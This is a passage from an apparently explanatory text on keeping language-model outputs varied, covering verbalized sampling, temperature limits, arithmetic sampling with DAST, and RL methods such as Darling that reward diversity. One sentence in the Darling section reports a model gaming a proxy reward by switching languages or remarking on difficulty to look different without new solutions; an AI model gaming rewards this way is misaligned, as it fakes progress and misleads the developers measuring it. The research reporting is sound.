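This is a power distribution combined with an ordinary tilt. Two equally good jokes no longer appear in the same proportions as in the base model, because the more familiar one gets a higher reward. A small β makes the effect stronger.

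To test for this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher likelihood more helpful, and the estimated bias was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the likelihoods. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but the estimates can't be used directly in the formula because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total.

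Verbalized sampling recovers some of the lost variety by changing only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. In theory, a model asked for a single joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution gives a typical distribution, which contains several jokes. The method works through any interface, since the model writes the probabilities as text. These need not match its actual token probabilities.

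The table shows average diversity scores, in per cent, across the models in the study.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five texts at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five texts with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for five texts at once accounts for between 59% and 89% of the gain. But when people compared pairs of stories, adding probabilities raised their ratings of variety more than asking for a list did. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated variety at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, the list alone produced nearly all the improvement.

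After Tulu 3's preference training, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity on poems, while ordinary prompts kept 24%. Much of the variety evidently remained in the model after training, though ordinary prompts produced little of it. Verbalized sampling lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, mainly in smaller models. In larger models, asking the model to think step by step before writing avoided this loss.

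### Why a higher temperature is a poor remedy

Raising the temperature spreads out the probabilities, but it doesn't distinguish unusual good tokens from bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, analyse this problem in 14 language models. They measure validity as the probability that an output is acceptable, and diversity as the effective number of valid outputs divided by the total number of valid outputs. If all four answers in the toy case are valid, the base model has a diversity of 3.1/4, or 78%.

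They identify two faults in the next-token distributions:

- The order is wrong when some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. Any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must then lose good options or admit bad ones.
- The shape is wrong when a few valid tokens have nearly all the probability and the rest are lost in a long tail of mostly invalid ones. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail.

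Small losses of diversity at each token multiply over a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for an idealised model in which every valid token ranks above every invalid one and probabilities fall by a constant factor with each rank. As the required validity approaches 100%, diversity can be at most about 1/2^m, where m is the number of positions with more than one valid token. With ten such positions, the model effectively uses less than a thousandth of the valid texts.

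When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, it ranked every valid token above every invalid one. A program given the number of valid tokens at each step could therefore keep exactly that many from the top and reach full validity and diversity. Standard cutoff rules did worse only because they cut the ranking in the wrong place. For random numbers, even keeping the correct number of tokens was not enough to reach full validity and diversity.

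For longer texts, the team labelled a token as valid if a judge model approved of the text that followed it. With every method held to at least 80% validity, sampling only from valid tokens for the first two steps gave a semantic diversity score of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 without a cutoff. Scores varied a lot between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15.

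This experiment supports steering with a lookahead value, which, unlike temperature or a cutoff, can rule out bad tokens anywhere in the ranking while leaving unusual good ones available. However, estimating the value takes a lot of computation, since the team had to complete and judge a text for every candidate token to produce its labels.

### More variety from the same distribution

A program can also make a set of samples more varied without changing the distribution of any single sample. Arithmetic sampling assigns every possible text a section of a circle, with a length equal to the text's probability. To draw k texts, independent sampling would pick k random points on the circle, while arithmetic sampling picks one random point and places the other k − 1 so that all k are evenly spaced. Each point on its own is still uniformly random, so each text follows the base distribution and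 average quality doesn't change.

In the toy case, 20 independent draws include D 64% of the time, while 20 evenly spaced draws always include it because its section covers exactly a twentieth of the circle. With four draws the benefit is much smaller, with D included 20% of the time for evenly spaced draws and 18.5% for independent ones.

In *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, Sato (2026) notes that the usual order of tokens around the circle is arbitrary. "Christmas" and "christmas" may be far apart, so two evenly spaced points can land on tokens with the same meaning. Sato's method, DAST, reorders the vocabulary once so that tokens with similar meanings are neighbours. The reordering takes a few minutes at most, and sampling then adds about two microseconds per token.

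He tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on ProtoQA, which asks questions with many reasonable answers, such as what people do before leaving for work. With three answers per question, evenly spaced draws covered 2 to 4 percentage points more of the popular answers than independent draws. Reordering the vocabulary contributed at most 0.33 points of that gain.

The method is worth using because it takes almost no extra computation, but it probably helps less with long solutions. A particular text with probability p is guaranteed to appear only if there are at least 1/p draws. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem are scattered around the circle in a huge number of tiny sections, so evenly spaced draws can miss them all. Once the k texts have different beginnings, the spacing also does little to make their later choices differ.

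### Training that rewards variety

The evidence against RL on diversity so far comes mostly from training that rewards only quality. GRPO already generates a group of answers to each question, so a developer can also reward an answer for differing from the others in its group.

Darling, a method from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a trained classifier to decide which answers in a group mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it. A wrong answer receives no reward, even if it is original. Suppose all four answers to a question are correct, but three use the same method and one uses another. The three similar answers each receive a reward of 1/3, and the unusual one receives 1. The average is 1/2, so training makes the unusual method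 more likely and the common one less likely.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over four competitions.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| GRPO with a reward for unusual word sequences | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Darling | 26.9 | 61.0 |

Darling improved both measures, so higher single-answer accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by 1.9 points at one attempt and 10.2 points at 128. Ordinary GRPO was still slightly ahead of the base model at 128 attempts, though it was behind on two of the four competitions.

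When rewarded for unusual word sequences as a proxy for diversity, the model learned to switch languages or comment on the difficulty of the problem. This made its answers look different without adding new solutions.

Darling also helped with open-ended requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced an average of 5.28 distinct responses per prompt on a novelty test. GRPO reduced this to 2.08, while Darling raised it slightly, to 5.49. Darling's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 55.2%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO and 31.9% before training.

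The diversity reward explains only part of these open-ended results. Darling also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that exaggerates tiny differences between noisy rewards. Omitting it from ordinary GRPO raised the win rate to 52.6%, which closed more than half of the gap to Darling, but raised the number of distinct responses only to 2.28. Using the diversity reward with the division kept in gave 3.35 distinct responses, and it took both changes to recover the original variety.

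Song and colleagues reward variety in final answers, which a program can compare without a trained classifier. They found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even in large samples, so counting them is practical. They tried two kinds of bonus:

- A historical bonus favours answers that have rarely appeared during training. It is 1/√n for an answer that has appeared n times.
- A batch penalty lowers the reward of an answer in proportion to how many others in the current group match it.

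The plain historical bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it kept sending the model back to answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus fixed this by penalising answers that had appeared often. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus becomes negative after the fourth appearance. This version generally had the best test results, but the batch penalty kept more variety at the end of training.

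The effect on variety was modest and appeared only on unsolved problems. In groups of eight answers to these problems, GRPO gave 4.8 distinct answers, the historical bonus 4.9 and the batch penalty 5.4. On solved problems, all three gave about 2.3.

These methods counter the claim that RL must reduce diversity, but Darling needs a classifier that recognises when two answers are equivalent, and Song and colleagues' bonuses need final answers that a program can compare. Neither study compared its trained models with a steering method that used the same amount of computation.

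### What frozen weights preserve

Steering leaves the base model unchanged, so a program can still sample from it. If the program takes half its samples from the base model and half from a steered sampler, every text keeps at least half its original probability. Finding a particular kind of output then takes, on average, at most twice as many draws as it would from the base model alone, however narrow the steered sampler is. The user can also change β, α or N for each question, whereas fine-tuning fixes the tradeoff between reward and diversity during training.

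The protection comes from keeping the original model, so a developer who fine-tunes can also get it by saving a copy of the original weights. This takes few extra resources if the training only added a small set of weights, which a program can switch off. Otherwise the developer has to store and run two models.

Steering also preserves only the variety the original model had. If the frozen model is Tulu 3 after its preference training, the poems it writes from ordinary prompts start with less than a quarter of the base model's diversity. When two poems earn the same reward, tilting the distribution can't make their probabilities more equal.

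A steered sampler's outputs can lack variety even when the model's weights are frozen. In the toy case, the effective number of answers under best-of-64 is 1.2, about the same as under the tilted distribution at β = 0.25. If a service returns one of these answers to each user, nearly everyone who asks the same question gets the same reply, although the model could have given others.
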